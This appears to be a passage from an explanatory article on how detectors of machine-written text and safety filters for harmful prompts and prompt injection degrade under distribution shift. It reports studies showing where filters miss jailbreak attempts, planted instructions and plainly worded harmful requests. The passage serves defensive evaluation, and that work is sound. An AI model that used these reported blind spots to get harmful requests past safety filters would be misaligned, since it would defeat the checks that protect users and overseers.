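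Five models make only ten pairs, and each model appears in four of them. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.24 to 0.94. Ren and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and mention an exception. GPT-5.5's sentences overlapped with those of Gemini 3 and Llama in a two-dimensional plot, but detectors trained on GPT-5.5 did poorly on other models. The correlation is consistent with a second experiment, in which detectors transferred much better among five models from Google's Gemini family.

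Training on a very large collection of text doesn't remove the problem. Pangram, a commercial detector, was trained on millions of texts from dozens of domains. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 abstracts, and Pangram flagged only 34% of them as wholly or partly machine-written. It was nearly perfect on older models, and did much better on GPT-5.4 after an update in May. In Pangram's own tests in March, the detection rate was 99.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length, or their choice of prompt and subject, might explain the difference. If so, Pangram's detection rate on a new model depends heavily on what the model is writing.

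### Learning from the texts under test

Ren and colleagues propose *test-time adaptation*, which means retraining a detector on the unlabelled texts it has to judge. In its simplest form, the method needs labelled human text and a batch of unlabelled text, and looks for a detector that does the following:

$$\text{minimise } P_{\text{unlabelled}}(\text{judged human}) \quad \text{while} \quad P_{\text{human}}(\text{judged human}) = 1$$

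As with WOODS, which trains an OOD detector on unlabelled traffic, the constraint means the detector can accept less of the batch only by rejecting machine text. Training the detector therefore doesn't require labels for the machine text or an estimate of how common it is.

The argument assumes that some detector can separate the two classes perfectly and that the human text in the batch comes from the same source as the labelled human text. Both assumptions held fairly well in the experiment with five models. The adapted detectors caught about as much of a new model's text as detectors trained on labelled examples from that model, and sometimes more.

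Half the unlabelled sentences in that experiment were machine-written. If only 2% of the bank's complaint letters are machine-written, a batch contains far less information about them, just as a batch of the bank's traffic did about rare outliers. The bank also can't adapt to a new model's letters until it has a batch of them.

A change of subject can hurt a detector more than a change of model. Ren and colleagues also used RAID, a benchmark of human and machine text from several domains. In five tests where the training and test text came from different domains, such as news and recipes, ordinary detectors had an AUROC of 61% to 80%. Adaptation raised this to 86% to 97%. But the unlabelled pool combined human text from the old domain with machine text from the new one, so the adapted detector may have partly learned to tell the domains apart.

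### Human writing changes too

Developers can generate as much text from a new language model as they like, but new human text is harder to get because nobody can be sure that a document written since late 2022 is free of machine writing. Ren and colleagues tested the effect of using old human examples by pretending that language models had arrived in 2010. They trained detectors on human abstracts from that year, then measured how many human sentences from 2010 and from 2020 the detectors classified as human.

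| Detector | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on 2010 text | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| Adapted, without the labelled 2010 human text | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Adapted, with the labelled 2010 human text | 91.1% | 85.9% |

By 2020, the ordinary detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of human sentences. Adapting a detector to unlabelled text from the test year prevented most of the decline. This worked best without the old human examples, but that version caught less machine text than an ordinary detector did.

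The same drift affects estimates of how much text is machine-written. A widely used word-frequency method, fitted to text from 2010, estimated that language models had written 2.3% of sentences in human abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% in those from 2020, although the true figure for both years is about zero.

In the bank's intent problem, the in-distribution class was the easy one to sample. In detecting machine-written text, samples of both human and machine writing go out of date, and some people who wrote their own letters are wrongly flagged as having used a machine.

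### What a guarantee covers

A detector can control such errors if it has a good sample of human text. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, compare the score of each new text with the scores of $m$ human texts. If $N$ of those score higher than the new text, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + N}{1 + m}$$

The detector flags the text if $p$ is at or below a chosen level, such as 5%. If 19 of 999 human texts score higher than the new text, $p$ is 2% and the detector flags it.

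As $m$ grows, the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level. This holds for any scoring method and any model that wrote the machine text, but it requires new human texts to come from the same distribution as the reference texts. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that scores vary widely between domains, so they set a separate threshold for each of eight, including news, law and medicine. If the user doesn't name a domain, the detector uses the largest of the eight p-values. That is a cautious choice, but the guarantee still doesn't cover texts outside the eight domains, such as complaint letters to a bank.

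The detection rate has no comparable guarantee. A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much human text the detector accepts when it misses a given share of machine text. The proof assumes that texts are long and that scores vary equally for human and machine writing. It also assumes that each score is calculated from the word probabilities of the model that produced the machine text. In practice the detector has to use the probabilities of one small open model, so the theorem doesn't apply to text from an unknown model.

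Zhou, Zhu and colleagues trained their detector on the eight domains, using rewrites by GPT, Gemini and Grok models as machine text. On new text from the same domains, its AUROC averaged over 99%, and at the 5% level it caught between 93% and 99% of machine text. They then tested it on 2,000 human texts and 2,000 GPT-4 texts from RAID:

| Chosen level | Human texts flagged | GPT-4 texts caught |
|---|---|---|
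| 1% | 0.7% | 45.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 78.0% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 90.6% |

The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level, but the detection rate fell.

A rival detector, ImBD, lost much more. It had come second on the eight domains after training on the same examples, but its AUROC on RAID was only 77.1%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which need no training on labelled examples, had done worse than ImBD on the eight domains but beat it on RAID, with 87.5% and 86.2%. Critics of collected outliers would predict this reversal. Yet the new detector also learned from a limited set of machine text and still beat all three with 95.4%, so a detector trained on a skewed sample can keep its lead.

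### Harmful prompts from an unseen dataset

Developers of safety filters often train and test them on prompts from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates the results. It combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in emails or other material that an assistant reads.

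The filters are simple linear classifiers whose inputs are the numbers a language model computes internally when it reads a prompt. Fomin first split the prompts at random, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing, then held out one whole dataset at a time.

| Language model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 91.2% |
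| Qwen 3.5 4B | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 99.8% | 82.9% |

The second column pools the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers (two of the datasets were merged), and their scales may differ, which could account for some of the drop. But accuracy also fell within individual datasets. On emails from the company Enron, all of them harmless, the Llama classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when it was trained without any Enron emails, which means it flagged about one in six. On five other datasets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points.

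Recall on held-out malicious datasets was just as uneven. The Llama classifier caught 98.9% of the prompts in one dataset of planted instructions, but 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The classifier built on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the prompts in the first dataset. The random-split results were all above 99%, so a developer who had only those results would not have known about these failures.

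One likely cause is that eleven of the datasets each contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can label those prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. A separate classifier identified the right dataset 86% to 97% of the time, depending on which internal features it used. Dataset recognition can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on datasets that contain both classes.

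Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, and they changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy removed the directions in the model's internal representation that best identify each dataset. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another, probably because some of what identifies a dataset also indicates harm.

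Two public detectors of prompt injection, both trained on collections of such prompts, failed in opposite ways on these data. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of instructions planted in outside material. Deepset's caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. The second result is a reminder that the harmless examples in a filter's training data can also cause it to fail.

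Even so, an AUROC of 83% to 92% on an unseen dataset is far better than chance. The classifiers generalized from one collection of malicious prompts to others, though much less well than the usual tests suggest.

### Are harmful prompts out of distribution by definition?

A filter trained only on safe text would avoid the need to collect harmful examples. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, argue for this approach on the grounds that adversarial prompts are "by definition out-of-distribution", since they have to depart from natural language to work. Their method, T3, uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions for assistants. It judges a new text as follows:

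1. Three embedding models each turn the text into a list of numbers.
2. Around each safe text, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its $k$ nearest safe neighbours. It records whether the new text falls inside any of these balls, and how many.
3. It draws a ball around the new text too, sized to reach the $k$ nearest texts in the test batch, and records whether any safe texts fall inside it, and how many.
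4. This gives four numbers for each embedding model, or twelve in all. A standard anomaly detector, fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe texts, flags unusual combinations.

For example, suppose an embedding is a single number, the safe texts are at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and $k$ is 1. Each ball then has a radius of 1. A new text at 2.5 falls inside two balls, and one at 9 falls inside none. Because of the third step, a message's score can depend on which other messages are in its batch.

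Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 against filters such as Llama Guard, PolyGuard and Google's Perspective API. The table gives false-alarm rates when the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts. The T3 results are for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine in its last step.

| Harmful texts | AUROC, T3 | False alarms, T3 | False alarms, best other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
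| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech on Twitter) | 99.1% | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 96.8% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 81.0% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (questions and answers) | 60.8% | 87.6% | 72.7% |

The best results, in the first two rows, are for tweets. The harmful texts came from each benchmark, but the safe texts always came from the collections of instructions, so a detector could score very well on those rows merely by distinguishing tweets from instructions. The test would need harmless tweets as well to rule this out.

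T3's results in other languages raise the same doubt. Its AUROC on toxic text was about 98% in each of 14 languages, although it had learned only from English prompts. T3 did as well in English as in the other languages, so it didn't need a change of language to detect toxic text. But if the safe half of each test was in English, the results can't show that T3 would classify a harmless question in Korean as safe.

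The premise fails when somebody makes a harmful request in ordinary words. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmful text that lies outside the region where safe text occurs. The premise is, in effect, that $\alpha$ is close to 1. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, with enough safe examples, the share of harmful texts that fall inside at least one ball approaches $1-\alpha$. The grandmother's savings request would fall inside a ball whoever sent it. T3's low score on BeaverTails suggests that many real cases are like this. PolyGuard and DuoGuard, two filters trained on harmful examples, had AUROCs of 81% and 85% there.

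The most direct test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers in which human raters had preferred one answer to the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, so both classes came from the same source. No method did much better than chance. They blame the data, since the preferred answers contain plenty of profanity and some pairs differ by a single word. They also report that T3 had an AUROC of 98% on 46 harmful requests that other researchers had written to look like innocent questions, but the safe prompts in that test again came from a different source.

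The opposite error is to flag text that is unusual but harmless, such as a request for a poem about photosynthesis in Old Norse. T3 is not trained to treat this kind of unusual text as safe. On OR-Bench, a benchmark built around harmless prompts that filters tend to refuse, Ganguly and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 22% for the better version of T3. That is lower than PolyGuard's 53% and DuoGuard's 44%, but higher than Llama Guard's 15%.

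Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that T3 works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions. They suggest using it as a fast first screen and passing borderline messages to a model that can reason about intent. For the savings request, that second model would need information about who is asking, which isn't in the text.
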